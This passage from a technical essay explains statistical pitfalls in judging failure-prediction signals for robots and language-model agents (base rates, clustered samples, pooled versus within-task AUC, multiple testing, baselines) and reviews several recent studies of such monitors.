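effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than others and 1 if they are identical. Take 50,000 moments from 400 episodes of 125 moments each. At ρ = 0.2, they are worth about 1,900 independent cases, and at ρ = 1 they are worth 400. The formula is for averages, so it gives only a rough idea for an AUC.

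Failures are even rarer. In Wang's arena, a collision ends the episode, so each episode contains at most one. If a quarter of the 400 episodes end in a collision, the 50,000 moments include 100 failures.

Wang's results show some of this effect. The correlation of 0.108, computed from about 50,000 states, has a 95% interval of ±0.014. If the states were independent, the interval would be about ±0.009. Roughly 19,000 independent states would give an interval as wide as Wang's.

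Agent runs by the same model on the same task also tend to have similar outcomes. One collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied has 6,727 runs, with about three attempts for each combination of model and task. Roughly 70% of the variance in outcomes is between combinations. By the same formula, those runs provide as much information as about 2,800 independent ones.

### Three measures of association

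Pearson's correlation with a yes-or-no label, which statisticians call the point-biserial correlation, simplifies to

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)).

M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores of the failures and of the harmless cases, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the base rate. For the five robot cases from earlier, this is (0.650 − 0.367) / 0.2857 × √0.24 ≈ 0.49.

The AUC, the share of pairs in which the failure scores higher, counts each tie as half a pair.

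The third measure is Youden's J, a gate's true positive rate minus its false positive rate at one operating threshold. For the five robot cases, a threshold of 0.35 gives J = 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A gate that fires at random has a J of about 0. If a team reports J on the same held-out set it used to pick the threshold with the highest J, the result will tend to be too high, so the team should pick the threshold on other data. J also gives the two rates equal weight, regardless of how much harm a collision or a needless stop does.

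### Why a fixed cutoff doesn't transfer

Wang's two cutoffs, 0.3 for the correlation and 0.65 for the AUC, can conflict badly, as a simple model shows. Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failures follow the same distribution shifted up by d.

Take a random failure and a random harmless case. The difference between their scores is normal, with mean d and variance 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

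AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. For the correlation, the difference in means is d. The variance of all the scores together is 1 + p(1 − p)d², because the gap between the two groups adds to the spread within them. Putting both into the formula for r gives

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))).

An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to d ≈ 0.54, and the table shows how the correlation changes as failures become rarer.

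| Base rate | r if AUC is 0.65 | r if AUC is 0.95 | AUC needed for r = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

At a base rate of 50%, the two cutoffs are almost equally strict. At 1%, a signal with an AUC of 0.95 fails the correlation cutoff. Next-step labels lower the base rate further. In the example with 400 episodes, only 0.2% of the moments come just before a collision. Under this model, a signal with an AUC of 0.97, the same as Wang's collision predictor, would then have a correlation of about 0.12 and would fail.

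Base rates can vary widely even within one benchmark. *HalluScan* (2026) found that the language models it tested hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense questions, 74% of open-domain questions and 93% of scientific questions. Under the normal model, a cutoff of r = 0.3 would require an AUC of about 0.92 for commonsense questions, 0.69 for open-domain and 0.81 for scientific.

Psychologists have long known about this. *When effect sizes disagree* (McGrath and Meyer) shows that the choice between r and d can change a study's conclusions because only r is sensitive to the base rate. *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005) includes a table of equivalent values of AUC, d and r. *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) gives the correlation for base rates of 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%, all much higher than the rate a deployed system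 should have.

Switching to a rank correlation doesn't remove the dependence on the base rate. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) gives Kendall's rank correlation with a yes-or-no label as 4p(1 − p)(AUC − 0.5), where p is the base rate. For an AUC of 0.65, the correlation is 0.15 at a base rate of 50% and 0.006 at 1%.

Real scores often aren't normally distributed, and converting between AUC and correlation can then give a value that is far off. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a yes-or-no rating of whether an agent's reasoning was clear and justified had a correlation of −0.833 with hallucination across 213 runs, and an AUC of 0.908. Under the normal model, the correlation for that AUC could be at most 0.68 in size. A team that needs both numbers should calculate both from its data.

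The AUC is the better basis for an admission threshold because it doesn't fall when failures are rare, and Smithson, in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*, notes that it is also robust to outliers. But it depends on which kinds of failure are in the sample. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides hallucinations into two types and shows that the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each type, weighted by how common the types are. If a signal has an AUC of 0.90 for one type and 0.55 for the other, its overall AUC is 0.73 when the types are equally common. When the harder type makes up 80% of the failures, the same signal has an overall AUC of 0.62, which is below Wang's cutoff.

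An AUC of 0.65 has no special meaning either. In the normal model, the gate with the highest J at that AUC catches 61% of failures but also fires on 39% of harmless cases, which is too many if the robot has to stop each time.

### How many failures the test needs

An AUC from a small sample can be far from the true value. A common approximation for its standard error, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, is

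SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where A is the AUC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and harmless cases, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Take an AUC of 0.65 from 50 failures and 450 harmless cases. Then Q₁ is 0.481, Q₂ is 0.512 and the standard error is 0.044. The 95% interval is 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.044, or about 0.56 to 0.74. The signal might be barely better than chance, or it might be fairly good.

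With ten times as many failures and ten times as many harmless cases, the interval shrinks from ±0.086 to ±0.03. With ten times as many harmless cases but the same 50 failures, it shrinks only to ±0.083. When failures are rare, precision depends mainly on how many there are, so logging more uneventful hours hardly improves it.

Li and colleagues' robot study offers a check on the formula. In 500 simulated episodes, 51 of them failures, they measured how much the robot's planned action varied when they reworded its instructions. This variation predicted failure with an AUC of 0.600. Their bootstrap interval was 0.512 to 0.683, and the formula gives nearly the same interval, 0.514 to 0.686.

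Some published comparisons use far fewer cases. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), small language models answered 200 trivia questions and got 5 to 12 right, depending on the model. With so few correct answers, the 95% intervals for the hallucination detectors' scores were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. On Llama-3.2-3B, a simple count of overlapping words scored 0.836 and the best of the other detectors scored 0.723, but the results didn't establish that any detector was better than the runners-up.

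A team should therefore compare the lower end of the interval, not the AUC itself, with the admission threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, a measured AUC of 0.75 passes if it comes from 50 failures and 450 harmless cases, because the lower end is 0.67. The same AUC falls just short with 30 failures and 270 harmless cases. This rule will also reject some good signals. Even with the larger sample, a signal whose true AUC is 0.75 would pass only about two times in three. Collecting more failures, for example from a simulator or staged tests, would reduce these rejections.

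The formula assumes independent cases, so teams with grouped data usually use a cluster bootstrap instead. The team draws whole episodes or tasks at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original sample, then calculates the AUC. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, resamples repositories for comparisons across tasks and individual tasks for comparisons within them.

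### Fixing the sign and counting the attempts

Before looking at the labels, the team should write down whether a high score means danger, because some definitions of AUC hide a wrong sign. In the 2019 paper with the formula for Kendall's correlation, AUC is the larger of two probabilities: that a failure scores higher than a success, and that it scores lower. A perfectly reversed signal therefore gets an AUC of 1.

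Some signals reverse direction from one kind of error to another. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several statistics of a language model's hidden states on different kinds of bad answers. Some statistics that detected factual errors had AUCs far below 0.5 on another kind of error. A team that picked the sign separately for each kind would report a good detector every time, but after deployment the team wouldn't know which sign to use.

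The same study found that the best layer to read was 30 or 31 for maths questions and between 14 and 16 for history and counting. Trying every layer with every statistic means running dozens of admission tests, so some signals will pass by luck. If a signal's true AUC is exactly 0.65, there is a 2.5% chance that the lower end of its interval is above 0.65. If 20 such signals have independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

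The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 signals, each needs a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one. In the example with 50 failures, that widens the interval from ±0.09 to ±0.13. Holm's method, which is less strict, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used Holm's method when they tested predictors at several points in a run. One result, with a p-value of 0.027, would have been significant on its own but wasn't after the correction.

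It is often better to choose one signal on development data and test only that signal on the held-out set. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) took a similar approach to testing whether the early part of a model's reasoning predicts its success. It fixed the features, the type of classifier and the pass criterion in advance, then used the test set once.

### Pooled and within-group comparisons

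A signal can have a high AUC because it separates hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent tries to fix each bug ten times, and succeeds nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. A predictor that uses no information about individual attempts assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy bug and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one.

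There are ten failures and ten successes, so the pooled AUC compares 100 pairs:

| Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Pairs | Which scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard bug | Easy bug | 81 | The failure |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 | Tie |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 9 | Tie |
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 1 | The success |

The pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each bug, every pair is a tie, so the within-task AUC is 0.50. The pooled result helps identify which bugs need a stronger model or closer supervision, but the predictor is useless for a gate that has to stop bad attempts and let good ones continue.

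In general,

pooled AUC = w × within-group AUC + (1 − w) × between-group AUC,

where w is the share of pairs in which both cases come from the same group. It is 18% in the Django example, but less than 0.1% in the large collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. With thousands of tasks, nearly every pair compares two different ones. Bulut derives the same formula and notes that w is exactly zero if the data contain one attempt per problem. The test set therefore has to include repeated attempts.

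The gap between pooled and within-task AUC is large in real data. In about 78,000 coding runs, a predictor given the first five turns had an AUC of 0.69 pooled and 0.54 within tasks. In another large collection, the pooled AUC was about 0.67, and the within-task AUC was 0.50 even after twenty turns. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that uses the first few tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether it will solve a problem. The probe's AUC at the fourth token was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems.

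Pooling isn't always so misleading. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared three detectors on two sets of questions. On TyDiQA-GP, all three did about as well within individual questions as they did when the questions were pooled. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, one detector did noticeably worse within questions than when they were pooled.

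How a team defines the groups also matters. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) pooled results from many agents and found that a predictor giving every task the same difficulty still had an AUC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this effect by comparing only runs of the same model on the same task. For a robot, the group might be a location, as with the two routes through the narrow passage.

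Pooling data can also reverse the ranking of two methods, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that one method can have a higher pooled AUC than another while doing worse within the separate parts of the data.

Checking a signal within subgroups can reveal where it fails or reverses, as Wang's correlation may have done near moving obstacles. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, found such a case when predicting how much a simplified decoder would harm a language model's text scores. Their predictor's error was 18.2% lower overall than that of a baseline that included text length, but 7.0% higher on one of the three models.

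Each subgroup has fewer failures, so these checks are imprecise. If 50 failures and 450 harmless cases come evenly from five buildings, the confidence interval for an AUC of 0.65 in one building is about ±0.19. With an interval that wide, a team can detect a strongly reversed signal but not a weakly reversed one. A team should choose a few important subgroups in advance and collect extra failures for them.

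### Baselines and negative controls

A signal may pass the test only because it reflects something simpler, such as the length of the episode. In Li and colleagues' study, a robot performed short manipulation tasks in simulation, and each episode ended when the robot succeeded or reached the time limit. Successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures took 28, so the step count alone predicted failure with an AUC of 1.000.

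When failed episodes run longer than successful ones, scoring a signal by its highest value over the whole episode can inflate its AUC, because a longer episode has more chances to produce a high value. Over whole episodes, four candidate signals had AUCs between 0.836 and 1.000. When Li and colleagues used only the first five planning steps, which every episode reached, the AUCs fell to between 0.444 and 0.629, and every interval included 0.5. With only 14 failures in 500 episodes, this test couldn't rule out a weak signal. In the later set, which had 51 failures, the rewording signal had an AUC of 0.600 and the other three stayed near chance.

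To test later warnings, Li and colleagues compared only the episodes still running at a given step. Rewording was the only informative signal for the first seven steps. By about step 12, two other signals had overtaken it, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79. The successful episodes still running by then were unusually slow, so these figures don't apply to all episodes.

Agent runs have the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues take their measurements after a fixed number of turns, because a run's halfway point can't be known until the run ends. They also repeat the analysis on only the runs that lasted at least ten turns, so that early and later measurements cover the same runs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) replaces an agent's confidence at each step with the step number to measure how much the position in the run explains by itself.

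Another baseline uses only what the team knows before the system starts. For maths problems, Bulut used the difficulty rating, the topic, simple counts from the problem's text, and which model was answering. This gave an AUC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised it to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.17. Because the interval includes zero, the measurements may not have helped, though a moderate benefit is still possible.

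The interval for the difference is the right thing to test, because a signal can pass on its own and still add little. In the collection of 6,727 agent runs, the failure rate of other attempts by the same model at the same task gave an AUC of 0.894. The run's content gave 0.726, which would pass Wang's cutoff. Together they gave 0.923, only 0.029 more than the failure rate alone.

A baseline made from past attempts can produce a misleading within-task AUC. To avoid using the outcome it is trying to predict, the team has to leave out the attempt it is scoring. The hard Django bug had nine failures in ten attempts, so the other nine attempts include eight failures if the current one failed and nine if it succeeded. The one success therefore gets the highest risk score, and the within-task AUC is 0 purely because of the arithmetic. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use the ordinary average for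 within-task comparisons, which gives every attempt at a task the same score and an AUC of exactly 0.5.

Negative controls are signals that should not predict the outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran their probes on random noise and on shuffled labels. They also ran them on a feature that contained the outcome, which should predict it. If noise gets a high AUC on a large held-out set, the test has a fault, such as cases that appear in both the training and held-out sets.

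Shuffling also gives a p-value. The team shuffles the labels within each task, so that every task keeps its number of failures, and recalculates the AUC. If b of B shuffles produce an AUC at least as high as the AUC from the unshuffled labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005.

Two other controls are useful for signals that change over time. The first replaces each episode's signal with one from another episode, matched step by step. If the AUC stays above 0.5, the reason may be that the signal and the failure rate both rise late in an episode. The second replaces each score with the one from, say, ten seconds earlier. If the AUC hardly changes, the signal probably identifies dangerous episodes or places rather than dangerous moments. A team could still use it to decide whether a robot should enter a room, but it would work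 poorly for deciding when to brake.

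## Which signals have passed in robots and language models

Robots offer the most direct comparisons, because researchers can record a set of attempts once and compute many signals on the same recordings. Most recent studies use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

*SAFE* (2025) compares 19 signals on models of this kind in simulation. It uses ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household jobs, and eight from a second simulator, SimplerEnv. It holds three of the LIBERO tasks and one task for each of SimplerEnv's two robots out of training to test each signal on new tasks. The table gives AUCs for five of the signals, averaged over three random choices of held-out tasks.

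| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average token entropy | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from earlier runs | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| LogpZO, a learned novelty score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Trained failure predictor | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The trained predictor is a small neural network that takes the robot model's internal features as input and learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. It had the highest average on new tasks. Token entropy did little better than chance. Its average covers only two of the four combinations of model and simulator, because it applies only to the two models that output movements as tokens. The trained predictor averaged 0.77 on new tasks in those two combinations.

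Distance and novelty scores did about as well as the trained predictor on familiar tasks, but their performance dropped more on new ones. The steepest drop was in SimplerEnv, where one distance measure's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.53, while the trained predictor's fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Each SimplerEnv robot has just one new task, so the new-task AUCs should mostly compare attempts at the same task. Differences in difficulty between tasks therefore can't explain much of the predictor's 0.85.

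In two of the four combinations, a signal based on ten sampled movements did slightly better than the trained predictor on new tasks. But sampling ten movements made the robot models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, while the trained predictor added less than a millisecond.

The length of an attempt may account for part of these results. The predictor in the table adds up its scores over time, so its output can only rise, and failed attempts often run until the time limit. A second version that doesn't add up its scores still had an AUC of 0.77 on new tasks, which suggests that the adding matters little. But *SAFE* scores every signal by its highest value over the whole attempt, which also tends to give longer attempts higher scores, and its comparison doesn't include a baseline that uses only length.

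Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, designed LogpZO for robots that do a single task. They trained a network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. If the network maps a new observation far from the centre of that distribution, the observation is probably unfamiliar. LogpZO did best of the signals they tried, all of which learn only from successes. *SAFE* trained its version of LogpZO on failed runs as well, but that version still lost 0.09 on new tasks.

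That drop makes sense because an unusual camera image often means something has gone wrong when a robot repeats one task, but on a new task most images are unusual even if the robot is doing fine. In one physical test, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey ones. The robot could still do the job, though it usually failed.

Ensemble disagreement, which did badly in Wang's arena, has a mixed record with robot arms. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compared the disagreement between two models with a cheaper signal that needs only one. Their signal measures how poorly the training demonstrations cover a new observation:

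u(z) = k(z,z) − k(z,Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z,z).

Here z is the model's internal description of the new observation, and Z holds the descriptions of the demonstrations. The similarity k(z,z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²) falls from 1 towards 0 as z and z′ move apart. K contains the similarities among the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration, u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.01, u is 0.01 at the demonstration itself, 0.64 at distance ℓ, and almost 1 at distance 3ℓ.

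On LIBERO's ten long tasks, this signal ranked the tasks by failure rate about as well as the ensemble did, and was up to 50 times faster to compute. But Keller and colleagues concluded that a signal does well on such a test mostly by identifying which tasks the demonstrations cover well. Within a task, chance variation in the robot's movements often decides the outcome, so the data provide little evidence about whether a signal can rank starting situations.

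They then deliberately altered the camera images, instructions or robot positions. One version of their signal was better than ensemble disagreement at choosing which attempts within a task to hand to a stronger model. The stronger model had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so handing attempts to it was more useful than it might be elsewhere.

### Signals that catch only some failures

A signal's results also depend on how the robot fails. *OGAM* (2026) caused failures by rewording instructions and tested a monitor that tracks which objects a robot model's attention falls on. All four models tested succeeded on the ten original instructions, but OpenVLA succeeded on only 63 of 130 rewordings. The monitor stopped 58 of OpenVLA's 67 failures and 3 of its 63 successes, for a J of 0.82. The monitor also stopped all 11 failures by π₀.₅, the most reliable of the four, but with so few failures,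 the 95% interval for the share stopped runs from about 72% to 100%.

In most of the failures it missed, the model's attention was on the right object but the arm made a physical mistake. Rewording instructions probably causes more confusion about objects than clumsy grasps, so a test with slippery objects might have given a much lower detection rate.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) found a related limit on a physical robot. Its probes read the robot model's activations and need no examples of failure. They outperformed every other method, including *SAFE*'s, on stacking blocks (AUC 0.87) and a task with utensils (AUC 0.81). They did worse on a task with coffee beans, where failures can happen by chance after normal-looking movements and may be visible in only a small part of the camera image.

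In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more kinds of failure by combining two signals. The first is the distance between the model's current features and those from training. The second is the mismatch between successive plans. The robot plans a stretch of movement, carries out the first part, then plans again, so the new plan overlaps with the unused part of the old one. A persistent mismatch in that overlap suggests trouble.

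Tests of both signals, plan mismatch and feature distance, covered six physical tasks, with about 80 runs for each model. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise how many alarms are correct as the threshold changes. A random signal scores the base rate, so these scores aren't comparable with an AUC. On a blocks task with the model π₀.₅, plan mismatch scored 0.95 and feature distance 0.73. On a drawer task with another model, X-VLA, plan mismatch scored 0.83 and feature distance 0.90. A gate that fires on either signal scored 0.81 on the blocks task and 0.91 on the drawer task. Combining the signals protected against choosing the wrong one, but on the blocks task it was clearly worse than plan mismatch alone.

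A single method's results can also vary a lot between models. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had an AUC of 0.99 with π₀.₅ on four simulated tasks, but only 0.58 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.65) with LingBot-VLA. For LingBot-VLA it read only the first six or eight frames of each attempt, which may explain part of the gap.

On a physical robot, the AUCs were 0.60 to 0.70. The robot data had only eight successes, and the AUC varied by about 0.1 depending on which attempts the monitor learned from. The small sample probably isn't the main reason for the drop, because the median AUC was still at least 0.86 with equally little simulated data from OpenVLA. The study attributes the difference to how much of each failure the recordings capture.

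### Wrong answers from language models

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the common uncertainty signals for language models on 646 research questions. Five open models answered each question eight times. The models could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. A separate language model judged whether the final answers were correct.

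The table shows AUCs at the end of the attempts, averaged over Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7, the two models for which the study reports semantic entropy. BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find online, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects.

| Signal | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
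| Stated confidence | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy from answer counts | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy from token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Across all five models, stated confidence at the last step had an average AUC of 0.85. Token entropy averaged about 0.66, which is slightly inflated because the study reports the best of six ways to combine the steps.

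One version of semantic entropy counts the answers with each meaning, and the other weights them by the probabilities the model assigned to their tokens. Counting was much better, so the token probabilities seem to have added more noise than information. Both versions have the drawback of requiring several complete attempts per question. All eight attempts also share one value, so semantic entropy can't distinguish the attempts that went wrong from the others.

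Stated confidence doesn't do well everywhere. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated customer service and got AUCs between 0.29 and 0.68 for nine combinations of model and business. At 0.29, the model tended to be more confident when it failed. The difference from research agents could be because a research agent's last statement of confidence is about an answer it has just checked, while a customer-service agent may be confident in its reply even though it has changed the wrong record.

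Activation probes also have a mixed record. McKenzie and colleagues' probe ranked high-stakes conversations well, but it only had to assess the text it was given. The probe that Bulut rebuilt couldn't predict which attempts at a problem would succeed.

### Warnings before an agent finishes

Uncertainty was a much poorer guide earlier in the research runs. Of the five signals that Li, Yu and colleagues could compute during a run, none had a mean AUC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway mean AUC only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined the five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

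Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early confidence figures can describe searches that no longer matter. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It then switched to the Nobel Prize clue, and by the time it combined both clues, its confidence was 55%. The combined search led to the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%.

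A conservative keyword search found at least one such switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success was within 0.15 of zero. It rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps later. This fits the explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, where confidence is more informative regardless. Comparing steps equally far from the end, with and without a recent switch, would separate the effect of the switch from the effect of being near the end.

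Tayebati and colleagues report better results with a signal designed for agents. At each step, their TRACER score takes the largest of four weighted numbers:

- how improbable the model found its own content words,
- how closely the agent repeated an earlier turn,
- how poorly a tool's response matched the agent's action,
- how poorly the user's reply matched the agent's message.

The score for a whole run is (1 − w) times the average of the riskiest steps, plus w times the single highest step. This gives weight to short breakdowns that an average over all steps would hide. For example, a ten-step run with eight steps at 0.1, one at 0.5 and one at 0.9 averages 0.22, so it looks less risky than a run with every step at 0.25. If we use the riskiest fifth of the steps and w = 0.5, the first run scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.25.

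TRACER had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.81 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.69 on the same runs. The airline has only 50 tasks, so even if half of them failed, an AUC of 0.735 from one run of each task would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.87.

These AUCs use complete conversations. Tayebati and colleagues also report that with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER crossed its threshold in the first fifth of the run for 97% of failed shop tasks. They count only failed runs, so a gate that fired at the first step of every run would score 100%. The AUC for Gemini 2.5 Pro on shop tasks was 0.67. Under the normal model described earlier, a gate with that AUC that catches 97% of failures also fires on about 90% of successes. The early alarms and the AUC use somewhat different versions of the score,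 so the actual share of successes flagged could be lower, but without that share, the 97% is little evidence that TRACER gives useful early warnings.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does control false alarms. It trains a small recurrent network, which updates its memory after each step, to predict whether a run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. The network's input is a record of each step, including the action, the tool and its result, but its only training labels are whether past runs succeeded. *PrefixGuard* then sets the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm.

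At that setting, PrefixGuard caught 56% to 93% of failures across four benchmarks of web, software and customer-service tasks. Two of the four simpler methods tested also caught most failures on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the end of the task. PrefixGuard's warnings came earlier, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 12 to 22 percentage points higher than that of the best simpler method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model that judged the same kind of records without further training, did far worse.

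Huang and colleagues describe dividing the runs into training and test sets. If both sets included attempts at the same task, the network could have learned which tasks are hard. This matters because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors for coding runs lost most of their accuracy when comparing attempts at the same task.

Several differences between the studies could explain why one is so negative and the others are positive:

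- **Task length and recovery:** BrowseComp runs took 32 steps on average, and agents often recovered from bad searches. In customer service, a wrong change to a customer's account may be hard to undo.
- **Moment of scoring:** TRACER's AUCs come after the conversation has ended, when stated confidence worked well for research agents too. PrefixGuard can predict failure within the next three steps, which is easier than predicting the final outcome from halfway.
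- **Information:** Li, Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on outcomes, but gave them only uncertainty scores. PrefixGuard's network reads what the agent did and what came back.

I think the information is the most important of these, because training on outcomes didn't help when uncertainty scores were the only input. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they compared two versions of their own method. The version that first sorted steps into a small set of learned categories did slightly worse than the one that used the full records directly, though the categories make alarms easier to inspect. The obvious test would be to run PrefixGuard on the BrowseComp runs, which nobody has done.

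### Thirteen checks on a deployed agent

Checks that engineers write by hand can look more trustworthy than a confidence score because each has a clear purpose. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xin Xu (2026) tested 13 such checks on an agent that builds interactive pages from written requests. The team running the agent wanted to know which checks were good enough to block a page from reaching users.

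Xu counted a build as broken if a vision model that judges every page rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work. A build was acceptable if it passed the judge, went live and drew no complaint. Xu ran the checks that read the source code on 175 broken and 175 acceptable builds, and the others, which load the page in a browser, on 235 broken and 315 acceptable builds. The table shows how often seven of the checks fired.

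| Check | Broken builds | Acceptable builds | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script error | 27% | 5% | +0.22 |
| Engine metadata | 33% | 16% | +0.17 |
| Version pinning | 17% | 9% | +0.08 |
| Manifest matches page | 0% | 3% | −0.03 |
| Interaction test | 21% | 23% | −0.02 |
| Editable schema | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Blank frame | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Only the script-error and engine-metadata checks separated broken from acceptable builds after Holm's correction for 13 tests. Version pinning had a p-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.39 after. The manifest check had a small effect in the wrong direction, and its result depended on which statistical test Xu used.

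The other nine signals did not detectably separate the two groups. Three never fired, and three fired on at least 96% of the builds in each group. The last three fired on some builds in each group at similar rates, and a larger sample might reveal a difference.

Even the best check, the script-error check, is weak. The AUC of a yes-or-no check is (1 + J)/2, which gives this one an AUC of 0.61, below Wang's cutoff of 0.65. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.31, slightly above Wang's other cutoff of 0.3. If 10% of builds were broken, the check would correctly flag 2.7% of all builds and falsely flag 4.3%, so 38% of its alarms would be correct. A narrower version that fires only on uncaught errors has a lower J of 0.16, but it fired on only 1 of the 315 acceptable builds. At the same 10% base rate, about 85% of its alarms would be correct.

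One of the checks that never fired was a detector for blank pages. People had labelled 90 of 239 screenshots as blank, and the detector fired on none of the 90, which puts the 95% upper bound on its detection rate at 3.3%. It samples a sparse grid of points and fires only if all of them have nearly the same colour, so a single point of another colour prevents an alarm. Changing its threshold wouldn't fix this, because average brightness, the property it roughly measures, had an AUC of only 0.59, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.67.

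The most general finding is that the testing software recorded skipped checks as passes. When it classified a page as unsafe to probe, it skipped every browser check except the script-error check, which monitors the page while it loads. In this sample, this happened for 39 of the 235 broken builds and only 1 of the 315 acceptable ones.

The same thing happened in the other three runs that Xu examined. Over all four, the software skipped 144 of 895 broken builds, or 16%, and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. If s is the share of broken builds that it skips, then

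recorded true positive rate = (1 − s) × true positive rate on the builds where the check ran.

The second factor can't exceed 1, so no check that needs a working page can catch more than about 84% of broken builds. In the main sample, a perfect check would catch 196 of 235. One that caught 90% of those 196 would catch about 176, or 75% of all 235. Improving the check can't raise the 84% limit, which comes from how the software handles dangerous pages.

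Xu recommends that the log record whether each check fired, ran without firing, or did not run. This would also provide a useful signal, since 39 of the 40 builds with a skipped check were broken. A gate that treated skips as alarms would have a J of about 0.16 from the skips alone. The narrow script-error check also fired on 39 broken builds and 1 acceptable one, so the two signals may flag the same pages.

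These results come from one product over a short period, and Xu chose the builds for convenience. The labels also depend on the vision model. In a larger set of tens of thousands of builds, 32.5% of the vision model's rejections listed no problem, which makes it hard to verify that those builds were broken. A check that found real faults the vision model missed would look worse in this test than it is.

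### A check on whole models

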